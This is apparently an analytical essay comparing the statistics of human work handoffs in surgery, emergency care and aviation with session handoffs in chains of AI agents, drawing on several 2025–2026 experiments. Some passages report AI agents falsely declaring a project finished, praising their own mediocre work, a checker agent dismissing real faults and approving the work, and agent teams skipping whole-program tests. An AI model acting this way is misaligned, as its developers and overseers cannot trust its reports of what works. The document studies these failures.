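Researchers can adjust for the operation's planned length, but that does not account for the damaged artery, so they would still attribute the resulting harm to the handoff. Adjusting for the actual length solves this problem but can hide any harm the handoff causes by making the operation longer. Suppose the surgeon waits half an hour while the new anesthesiologist gets oriented, and the extra time raises the patient's risk of infection from 10 to 12 percent. If researchers compare such patients with others whose operations took equally long without a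 handoff, they will find a 12 percent risk in both groups and conclude that the handoff was harmless.

*Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* examined which staff make mistakes with drugs. It left the duration of anesthesia out of its model, although anesthesia lasted 251 minutes on average in cases with an error and 216 in the others. The reason given was that the person giving the anesthetic could affect how long it lasted. Leaving duration out is harder to defend in a study of handoffs, because longer operations clearly lead to more handoffs.

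Adjusting for events during surgery carries the same risk. According to Zou and colleagues, a Canadian study of 14,421 heart operations adjusted for blood transfusions, and the American study of bowel surgery adjusted for blood loss. This makes sense if the bleeding came before the handoff, but bleeding that came afterward may be part of the harm the study was supposed to measure, for example if the new anesthesiologist did not know that the patient took blood thinners.

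In *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department*, a Quebec City study, patients with a handoff waited a median of 12.7 hours between seeing the emergency doctor and seeing a specialist, compared with 2.4 hours for those without one. Long waits cause handoffs, so the researchers adjusted for them. But if a new doctor repeats tests before calling the specialist, the handoff causes some of the wait, and the adjustment removes any harm from that extra wait from the estimate.

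### Counting from the wrong moment

Patients have to survive until a shift change before anyone can hand them off. Suppose 1,000 patients enter a hospital and 50 die in the first two days. On the third day, half of the remaining 950 change doctors, and 8 percent of each half later die, so changing doctors has no effect. Yet the death rate is 8 percent (38 of 475) among patients who changed doctors and 17 percent (88 of 525) among those who never did. Changing doctors seems to halve the risk of dying only because the group that never changed includes all the early deaths.

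Immortal time bias arises when patients in one group could not have died during part of the study period. A published letter, *Possible Immortal Time Bias in Study of Antibiotic Treatment and Outcomes*, raises this possibility about a study of asthma. Patients who received antibiotics for at least two days stayed in hospital a day longer than similar patients who did not. But a patient who went home after one day could not have counted as treated. The same error can make handoffs look safe in a study of deaths and harmful in a study of length of stay, because patients must survive and remain in hospital long enough to be handed off.

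The remedy is to treat a handoff as a change in a patient's status at a particular moment. Researchers would compare a patient whose anesthesiologist left three hours into surgery with patients who were still in surgery at that point but kept the same anesthesiologist, and count only later complications. A 2021 study of Medicare patients by Goodwin, Li and colleagues used a version of this approach.

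This deals with the early deaths and, if the records are detailed enough, the damaged artery, but it does not help if the two patients already differed at three hours in ways nobody recorded.

### Evenings and weekends

Handoffs cluster around shift changes, when other hospital conditions also change. In Quebec City, 67 percent of patients who arrived between 4 p.m. and midnight had a handoff, compared with 39 percent of those who arrived during the day. Suppose an operation passes to the evening team at seven and ends at ten. The patient then goes to a ward with fewer nurses, and nobody notices for an hour that his breathing is getting worse. In a comparison of patients with and without handoffs, harm caused by thin night staffing may appear to come from the change of anesthesiologist.

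Adjusting for the time an operation started may not fix this, because whether it runs through a shift change depends on its start time and length together. An operation that starts in the evening begins with the evening team. In Atlanta, the supervising anesthesiologist changed in only 16 percent of operations that started in the evening or on a weekend, compared with 22 percent of the others.

The Ontario study of heart surgery by Sun and colleagues shows how hard such results are to interpret. Handoffs were associated with more deaths only in operations that started during regular working hours. The replacement may have been less familiar with the case than a night colleague would have been, but an operation that starts in the morning and is still going at the end of the day has probably also had complications, which could explain the additional deaths.

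### Staff choose which cases to hand off

Zou and colleagues write that the more complex or urgent an operation is, the more anesthesiologists avoid handing it off, even when their shifts end. This can hide the harm of handoffs, because the patients who are handed off tend to be at lower risk already. Suppose that without handoffs, 12 percent of all patients would have a complication, but only 8 percent of those whose operations are simple enough to hand off. If handoffs raised the risk for this second group to 10 percent, patients who were handed off would still have fewer complications than average.

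Emergency doctors in Quebec City handed off 24 percent of patients in the most urgent category and 58 percent of those in the second least urgent, probably because specialists took over the most urgent patients quickly. Because the patients handed off were generally less urgent, fewer of them died in hospital: 7.8 percent, compared with 9.4 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between the two groups, patients with a handoff had an 11 percent higher risk of dying in hospital, though chance could explain this.

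The opposite kind of selection happens when a worker in difficulty asks for relief, as overloaded air traffic controllers sometimes do. Where handoffs are rare, such cases could make them look more dangerous. Lack of practice could have the same effect, as Glance and colleagues suggest in an editorial quoted in Medicom's *anesthesiology handover during cardiac surgery associated with increased mortality*. A hospital that started handing off many more patients could help distinguish the two explanations. If practice matters, its handoffs should become safer gradually as staff gain experience, but if selection matters, they should look safer at once because routine cases would outnumber the difficult ones.

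### What counts as a handoff

The word "handoff" covers different events in different studies. *The Evidence Base for Optimal Conduct of Handoffs*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, treats "shift change" and "duty relief" as separate types, while Zou and colleagues use "duty relief" for permanent changes at the end of a shift.

Studies differ on whether a handoff has occurred when an anesthesiologist takes a 20-minute break and then returns. In the Wake Forest study, any change of supervising anesthesiologist counted as a handoff, however short, and 40 percent of patients had one. In the New York study of heart surgery, a handoff counted only if different people started and finished the case. Including breaks can hide the harm of complete handoffs. If a complete handoff caused four extra complications per 100 patients and a break caused none, a study in which three quarters of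 the recorded handoffs were breaks would find only one extra per 100.

Researchers often have to infer handoffs from records made for other purposes. Researchers in Quebec City counted a handoff if a patient's time with the emergency doctor crossed a shift change, unless a specialist saw the patient within the first hour of the new shift. When they instead counted every patient whose stay crossed a shift change, the estimated increase in deaths fell from 11 to 5 percent, and a 6 percent increase in intensive care admissions became a 2 percent decrease. None of these differences was statistically significant. But the wider definition included patients whom a specialist was about to take over, and the change of emergency doctor probably mattered little for them.

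The choice of what to adjust for can matter as much as the definition, as the Atlanta results showed. O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues think this choice explains some of the disagreement between anesthesia studies. Three of them had written a letter to the journal JAMA about the Ontario study.

### Better handoffs can uncover more errors

A good handoff may lead staff to record errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Suppose a ward makes 100 errors a month and records 40 of them. A new protocol reduces the true number to 80, but because receivers now ask more questions, staff record 60 percent of them. The recorded count rises from 40 to 48, so the protocol seems to have made care worse.

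If this happened in the nine-hospital study of I-PASS, errors fell more than the study reported. The effect can also make handoffs look harmful. In the 2021 Medicare study, patients who had seen several hospitalists received slightly more new diagnoses of harmful drug effects. The extra doctors may have caused some of these problems or recognized ones that the first doctor had missed.

### What each design can show

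**Randomized trials** keep duration, timing and staff's choices from biasing the comparison, because chance decides who has a handoff. They measure the average net effect for the kinds of cases they include. However, the handoffs in a trial may not be typical. HandiCAP's supervisors, for example, knew which patients were due to have one.

Detecting rare disasters would take a much larger trial than HandiCAP. If a disaster followed one handoff in 2,000, a trial would need about 6,000 handoffs for a 95 percent chance of including at least one disaster.

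Schedule-based natural experiments use a staff rota in place of random assignment. They are cheap and can cover hundreds of thousands of patients, but they assume that the schedule is unrelated to how sick patients are and affects patients only through the handoff. In the study by Farid and colleagues, patients who arrived near the end of a doctor's rotation had slightly fewer chronic illnesses on average (6.7 versus 6.9). Hospitals may give easier patients to doctors who are about to leave, which could hide some of the harm from handoffs.

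Doctors at the end of a rotation may also be tired, which could harm patients even without a handoff. Farid and colleagues adjusted for the number of days the doctor had already worked and got similar results. They could not separate the harm of losing the first doctor from the benefit of a second doctor's fresh look. They also left out stays of more than two weeks, so the study would have missed any bad handoff that kept a patient in hospital that long.

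**Introducing a protocol at staggered times** can show how much harm better handoffs prevent. Suppose three hospitals adopt a protocol in January, May and September. If errors fall at all three in May, the cause is probably something else, such as new software. If they fall at each hospital just after it adopts the protocol, the protocol is a more likely cause. This method requires months of data collection at several sites, and it doesn't measure the harm that remains after a good handoff.

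Studies at a single site are easier to run but less informative. In *Teamwork and mental workload in postsurgical pediatric patient handovers*, observers rated 31 handoffs before a change in procedure and 30 after it. The share of preparation steps that staff completed correctly rose from 79 to 99 percent, but the study was too small to show whether fewer children came to harm.

The much larger Wake Forest study did look at harm. In Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Quality Improvement Initiative Increased Patient Safety and Reduced Adverse Effects During Handovers* (2023), the anesthesiologist Scott Segal calls its results the first known data to show that structured handoffs improve patients' outcomes. The nine-hospital I-PASS study had already reported fewer preventable injuries in 2014, though not in anesthesia. A hospital in Wake Forest's position can measure the gap in outcomes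 between patients with and without a handoff, then check whether the gap shrinks after the new tool is introduced. If long operations widen the gap equally in both periods, their effect cancels out in the comparison.

**Simulation** lets researchers give every participant the same patient, which removes differences in risk between patients. They can plant an error, see whether the receiver finds it, and include a group that works without a handoff. But nobody gets hurt in a simulation, participants know they are being watched, and a one-hour exercise cannot recreate a week of getting to know a patient. Researchers can also use simulation to prepare for a study on real wards. *Handoffs and transitions in critical care (HATRICC)*, a study protocol, describes a plan to test a new handoff procedure on small groups in simulation before introducing it in two intensive care units.

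The best design therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Best design | Second best | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are patients worse off, on average, than if the first worker had stayed? | Randomized trial | Schedule-based comparison | Cohort study with adjustment |
| How much harm can a better protocol prevent? | Staggered introduction in random order | Staggered introduction in a chosen order | Before-and-after study at one site |
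| What gets lost, and why? | Simulation | Observation of real handoffs | Incident reports |
| Can a handoff cause a rare disaster? | Investigation of individual cases | Very large cohort study | Randomized trial of ordinary size |
| What is the continuity cost? | Simulation with a rested worker who carries on alone | Randomized trial of short tasks | Comparison with workers who are already tired |

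The last question has received the least attention, because hospitals mainly need to know the net effect. A laboratory could estimate the harm from lost continuity by randomly assigning some people to finish a task themselves and others to hand it off halfway, using tasks short enough that nobody gets tired. Researchers could also separate out the benefit of fresh eyes by counting the errors that the first worker made and the second corrected.

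## What carries over to chains of AI agents

In November 2025, Anthropic compared AI sessions to shift workers without memory. Claude Opus 4.5, working through successive context windows, could not build a good copy of the claude.ai website from a one-line request. It often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. The next session had to guess what had happened from half-built, unexplained code, and spent much of its time getting the basic site to work again.

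Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would sometimes see a lot of working code and declare the job finished. The night supervisor in Houston made a similar mistake when he saw a blank work card and released the plane. Neither could tell from what they saw that something was missing.

Anthropic's harness dealt with both failures by making the first session write things down instead of building the site. It produced four things:

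- a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it and a mark showing that it did not work yet
- a log in which every session records its progress
- a version history, so that later sessions can see and undo earlier changes
- a script that starts the site.

Each later session read the log and the version history, built one feature, and left the code tidy enough for someone else to start the next one. AI Engineer (2026), in a write-up of a conference talk, adds that the team stored the feature list in the JSON data format because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text file. A guide by JR Academy recommends a quick test at the start of every session, because new code can hide an existing fault. An incoming mechanic might walk around the whole plane before touching it for a similar reason.

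flyingpenguin's *Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents* objects to the comparison with shifts because shift workers are equals, whereas Anthropic's first session sets the rules for all the others and is more like a parent. That is a fair description of the first session, but the later sessions have the same abilities and role as each other, and they pass on unfinished work as shifts do.

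### Why the fixes go stale

Two later reports describe how newer models quickly made parts of such a harness unnecessary. Sonnet 4.5 had needed context resets, but with Opus 4.5 they became what Anthropic called "dead weight". With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into "sprints" of one feature each, and the model worked on a music program for over two hours without them. A second agent, which had checked the work after every sprint, now checked it only at the end. It still found real gaps, such as a record button that did not record.

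These are one engineer's observations of a few runs, but they suggest that a finding about agents may hold for only one generation of models. The human evidence lasts longer because people's memory and stamina change little from one decade to the next, so a 2005 study of nurses is still relevant to nurses today.

### From shifts to an argument against chains

The comparison with shifts suggests an argument against replacing long-running agents with chains:

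1. The boundary between two sessions loses the same things as a shift change.
2. The loss grows with the number of boundaries.
3. Remedies that work for people, such as structured notes, work for agents.
4. Chains therefore cost too much to replace long-running agents.

The better the remedies work, the less a chain of agents loses. The premise about remedies therefore supports the conclusion only if the limits of the human remedies also carry over to agents, leaving a substantial loss even when everyone follows good practice.

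### Do sessions lose the same things as shifts?

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much is lost at a single handoff. The researchers chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web searches for obscure facts, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks. They interrupted each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from the summary. Across the twelve models they tested as summary writers, agents finished an average of 56.7 percent of the tasks. With summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5, they finished 68.5 percent.

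These losses of 30 or 40 percent, which would rule out chains altogether if they occurred at every boundary, overstate the harm. After the interruption, the agent could take only as many steps as one successful run had needed to finish, so it had few to spare for working out where the task stood. Luck in selecting the tasks also widens the gap. An agent that solves a task nine times in ten has a 73 percent chance of passing three trials in a row, but it will still fail one new attempt in ten even without an interruption. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that resumed with its full history and the same number of steps.

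The differences between kinds of work are more informative.

| Point of interruption | Web searches finished | Software repairs finished |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| Halfway | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| Three quarters of the way | 34.6% | 86.1% |

A half-finished repair is in the files, where the next session can find it. Even without a summary, agents that received the partly repaired code finished 58 to 72 percent of the repairs. The summary added about 14 percentage points at the halfway and three-quarter marks and nothing at the quarter mark. A search leaves much less in the files. If an agent has ruled out forty candidates, only its notes can keep the next session from checking them again, and a session that starts late in the task has few steps left for rechecking.

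Chen and colleagues also found that summaries misled agents in two ways. When a summary left something out, the agent repeated work until it ran out of steps. When a summary presented a tentative finding as settled, the agent tended to stop too early. The second error resembles the inherited diagnosis of pneumonia, which looked more certain each time a doctor passed it on.

Agents can also lose their place in a task. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate simulated apps. They restored the same moment in a task several times and let the agent continue, either with its recent history intact or with a new summary in its place. Across 590 such moments and 4,640 continuations, the summary led to about one extra failed action per nine continuations at the first step. Repeated actions became more common from the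 second step. The agents could look up any forgotten fact in the apps, so missing facts are probably not the whole explanation. Min and colleagues think a summary weakens the influence of recent events, so the agent is less able to keep track of what it has already done.

Air traffic controllers showed no clear rise in errors after taking over, but they watch the traffic before they start. An agent that resumes from a summary has no such overlap with the agent before it.

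Agents have a large advantage over hospitals because they can have a complete record of the work. Anthropic now stores the full log of a run outside the context window, where the agent can reread any part of it. This could preserve much of the familiarity with the work that is lost when a human doctor or programmer leaves, including the reasons for rejected designs if the agent wrote them down at the time. But the log helps only if an agent thinks to look for the relevant information. The night shift in Houston could have looked at the left side of the tail at any time but had no reason to.

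Agents also read quickly. In the takeover experiment by KC and Budathoki, the opening prompt was typically 87,000 characters long with the sender's full history and 10,000 with notes. At roughly four characters per token, even the full history would fill about 2 percent of a million-token window. The relay programmers stalled because reading took up their ten minutes, but an agent with a large window is far from a comparable limit.

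Long histories still cost money, because the model processes them again at every step. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) found that when Claude Opus 4.7 took over a task from a smaller model, each of its steps cost 2.2 times as much with the full history as with a summary.

The premise is therefore roughly right about what is lost, but wrong about how much. Sessions lose little of what is in files, but much more of what exists only in the conversation.

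### Does the loss grow with every boundary?

Agents cross boundaries far more often than people do. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now a routine part of long runs, and harnesses trigger it well before the window is full to avoid context rot. A 20-million-token run, like those in Vending-Bench, needs at least 20 windows of a million tokens, so it has at least 19 boundaries. A harness that compacts every 200,000 tokens would create 99 boundaries.

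The total loss depends heavily on the loss at each handoff. Suppose each handoff has the same independent chance of losing something that ruins the project.

| Chance of a fatal loss per boundary | Projects that survive 19 boundaries | Projects that survive 99 boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 91% |
| 1% | 83% | 37% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.6% |

Real losses are not independent. A session that finds a failing test may recover something an earlier session forgot, and a false statement may survive in every later summary. The true loss rate must also be far below CompAct-Bench's for at least some work. *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (Mollick, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5 working for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long, and a run of that length probably crosses many boundaries.

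The best evidence that losses accumulate comes from another part of the study by Min and colleagues. They ran an agent on 147 tasks, both with its full history and with progressively smaller limits on its context, which forced it to compact more often. The success rate fell as the limit shrank, more steeply on longer tasks. The agent also became less reliable, solving more tasks in only one of two attempts. However, a smaller limit both creates more handoffs and leaves less room for each summary, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the number of handoffs from that of their quality.

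Deleting the oldest part of the history worked at least as well as summarizing it, except at the tightest limit, where agents solved 72.8 percent of the tasks with summaries and 42.2 percent with deletion. When an agent can look facts up again, an exact record of the last few steps may be more useful than an overview of everything, though a human sender who had to choose would probably write the overview.

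*T1* (2026) reports that during the training of another agent, a wrong setting caused 98.3 percent of attempts at a full summary to fail, leaving the agent with a short fragment of its history. The agent repeated finished work, and its average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. The training run kept producing results, so it was easy to mistake the extra turns for the agent working harder.

Loss does seem to increase with the number of handoffs, but there is no basis for assuming a fixed rate of loss per handoff and compounding it over a hundred of them. The loss should grow slowly in a software project with good tests and much faster in an investigation whose findings exist only in notes.

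### Do human remedies work for agents?

Notes help agents, but they reduce effort more than they improve results. KC and Budathoki interrupted an agent at 181 points in 75 software repairs and had agents running on three models take over, 2,172 times in all. Agents given notes solved 1 to 11 percentage points more of the tasks than agents given only the code, but the gain was statistically significant for only one of the three models. Notes with fixed headings, the closest equivalent to I-PASS, did no better overall than free-form summaries.

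When the sender had not solved the task, agents given only the code finished 14 to 24 percent of the repairs, depending on the model. The best kind of handoff raised this to 24 to 28 percent. Information about the sender's work was especially useful after a failed test, because the code does not show what the sender tried or why it failed. The models were fairly small, so stronger ones might use notes better or need them less.

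Like the nine-hospital study of I-PASS, the experiment had no group without handoffs.

Sometimes an agent does better without the sender's history. In an experiment with 58,000 runs, Ganz and colleagues had a model take over software repairs from a stronger or weaker one. The receiving model always got the partly edited code.

| Change of model | Solved with full history | Solved with code only | Solved by the receiving model working alone |
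|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger Claude | 69.2% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| Weaker to stronger GPT | 67.5% | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Stronger to weaker Claude | 65.6% | 60.9% | 54.6% |
| Stronger to weaker GPT | 81.0% | 75.4% | 63.6% |

Weak models did better when they inherited a strong model's history, but a strong model did worse after inheriting a weak one's. With Claude, discarding the weaker model's work and starting again cost $0.90 per task, including the wasted work, against $1.61 for continuing with the full history. Hospital protocols don't include withholding information from the next shift. The closest human equivalent is the suggestion that a night doctor should examine a patient before hearing the evening doctor's diagnosis.

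This experiment shows that a fuller handoff is not always better. It does not show whether the sender's history helps or hurts when the sender and receiver are the same model, as they are in an ordinary chain.

#### Who is responsible for the whole?

Dividing work among agents can leave nobody responsible for the result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. The researchers measured safety by the share of cases the program caught.

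With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two slightly older models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix the program. These differences in behavior accounted for 84 percent of the gap.

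That percentage may be too high, because the model that classified the agents' behavior had access to each run's outcome. The same behaviors explained the gap less well in a second task, building a news recommender. A program that catches fewer cases is also cheaper, so the teams were partly making a different trade-off rather than just doing worse work.

Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and appoint a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any file.

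These agents worked in parallel under a manager, so the experiment doesn't test chains. But a session in a chain that is told to build one feature is in a similar position. It may leave a fault elsewhere in the program for a later session, which may then do the same. A harness could copy the remedy by, for example, giving every tenth session the sole job of testing the whole product and fixing the faults it finds.

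#### A second look from the same model

Successive sessions usually run on the same model, so a new session is less likely to notice its predecessor's mistakes than a person is to notice those of a colleague with different training. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. If a new session also favors what its own model would have written, it may accept its predecessor's mistakes. The tests compared a model's output with a person's work, not with another session's, so they are not direct evidence of this.

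Anthropic's engineer noticed a similar leniency. Agents praised their own mediocre work, and a separate checking agent at first found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It became a useful critic after the engineer rewrote its instructions several times. Making a separate agent skeptical was easier than making an agent critical of its own work, which suggests that a second look from the same model has some value if its instructions are different.

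#### Rehearsing a handoff

Developers can also use remedies that human teams can't, such as copying a project, trying several summaries and keeping the one that works best. Min and colleagues used this approach to improve the instructions for writing summaries. They let an agent take a few steps from each candidate summary, counted failed and repeated actions, and revised the instructions to favor summaries that led to fewer of both.

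The improved instructions outperformed other ways of compressing the history. With them, a different model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, solved more tasks than it did with its full history. The results are preliminary, but they show that splitting an agent's work can sometimes improve its performance.

Human remedies carry over only in part. Written notes save agents work, as they do for people, but peer review looks less dependable for agents, and rehearsal may be more useful than any hospital checklist.

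### Which human findings apply?

| Finding about people | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facts disappeared over five handoffs, even with note-taking | Partly | Agents can copy files exactly, but summaries still lose facts |
| Doctors in Geneva passed on about half of what mattered | Yes | Models also leave out things that the next session needs |
| Medical errors fell after hospitals introduced I-PASS | Partly | Notes save agents many steps but raise their success rate less |
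| Nobody recorded the missing screws on Flight 2574 | Yes | Sessions also leave undocumented, half-finished work, though automatic tests can find some of it |
| Controllers' errors hardly rose after a change of controller | No | Agents made more failed actions immediately after a summary replaced their history |
| Patients went home later under a new doctor | Partly | A session can reread the full log, but may not know what to look for |
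| Code outlasts its authors, but their reasons often do not | Yes | The next session can see the files but not the failed attempts behind them |
| Ten-minute relays stalled when reading filled the turn | No | Notes take up a tiny share of a large context window |
| Follow-the-sun teams use the hours when one site is asleep | No | A single agent can already work around the clock |
| Interns in Boston made fewer serious errors on shorter shifts | Partly | Sessions don't get tired, but a long context can lower the quality of their work |
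| Replacement anesthetists found existing errors | Partly | A new session may share its predecessor's blind spots |
| One planned change of anesthesiologist did no measurable harm | No | A long chain has many boundaries, and no colleague stays in the room |

Findings about how handoffs fail carry over best to chains of AI agents. The numbers hardly carry over, because they depend on how people remember, read and get tired.

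### What would show that chains cost too much?

The premises concern only what is lost when work passes from one agent to the next, so even where they hold, it does not follow that chains are a bad choice. A developer choosing between designs needs to know the net effect of using a chain instead of the best available long-running agent, including any faults that agent has because of its long context.

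No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made that comparison on a task lasting many hours, with the same model and the same budget. The closest ones leave out something important:

- Min and colleagues compared full histories with repeated compaction, but on tasks short enough for the full history to fit.
- Liu compared a chain of agents with a single agent, but only in simple games.
- Anthropic's engineer compared a single agent with the full harness on a program for making video games. The harness cost over 20 times as much and produced a game that worked, which the single agent did not. But the harness added a planner and a checker and ran without resets, so the comparison measures the value of those roles and not the cost of handoffs.

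Today's long-running agents already compact their own histories, so the practical choice is between one agent that repeatedly summarizes its past and a chain of new agents that receive notes. The two may lose similar amounts of information.

The more important difference for safety is how developers train the two. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a method in which every segment and summary in a run shares one reward for the whole task. A chain trained this way would have the drawbacks of handoffs but little of the safety benefit that Carlsmith hoped for.

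Rewarding each session only for its own work would keep the horizon short, but it would give the agent no incentive to write good notes for the next session. In the video game chains by Tessler and colleagues, players wrote their notes knowing that their bonus depended partly on the next player.

A compromise would be to score each handoff by the next session's first few steps. This also has a practical justification, since *RECAP* (2026) points out that a reward for the whole task is weak evidence of whether any one summary was good. Min and colleagues came close to this, but they changed only the instructions, not the model, and chose the final version by its results on complete tasks. It is still unknown whether training on such short-term scores produces good handoffs over a long project.

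#### A moving target

Even a good measurement would soon be out of date. Suppose a project has 100 features, and a long context and session boundaries each cause some to fail.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Features an unimpaired agent would complete | 80 | 90 |
| Lost in one long run because the context degrades | 10 | 1 |
| Lost at the boundaries of a chain | 12 | 6 |
| Completed by the long-running agent | 70 | 89 |
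| Completed by the chain | 68 | 84 |

The newer model loses half as much at handoffs, and the chain completes 16 more features than before. But the chain now falls 5 features short of a single long run, up from 2, because long runs have improved even more. Anthropic's experience with resets fits this pattern, though the gap could shrink if models learned to write much better notes.

Researchers could at least avoid the confounding that affects studies of surgery. They can copy a project partway through, let the current session continue with one copy and give the other to a new session, so both start from the same state. This is practical for short tasks, as the 58,000 runs by Ganz and colleagues show.

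Trials on long tasks cost more. A simple trial would need about 1,100 runs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in success from 80 to 75 percent. At $124 per run, which is what Anthropic's music program cost to build, the trial would cost about $270,000. Comparing matched copies, or counting working features instead of finished projects, could reduce the number of runs. A leading AI company could easily afford the trial and could repeat it for each new model.
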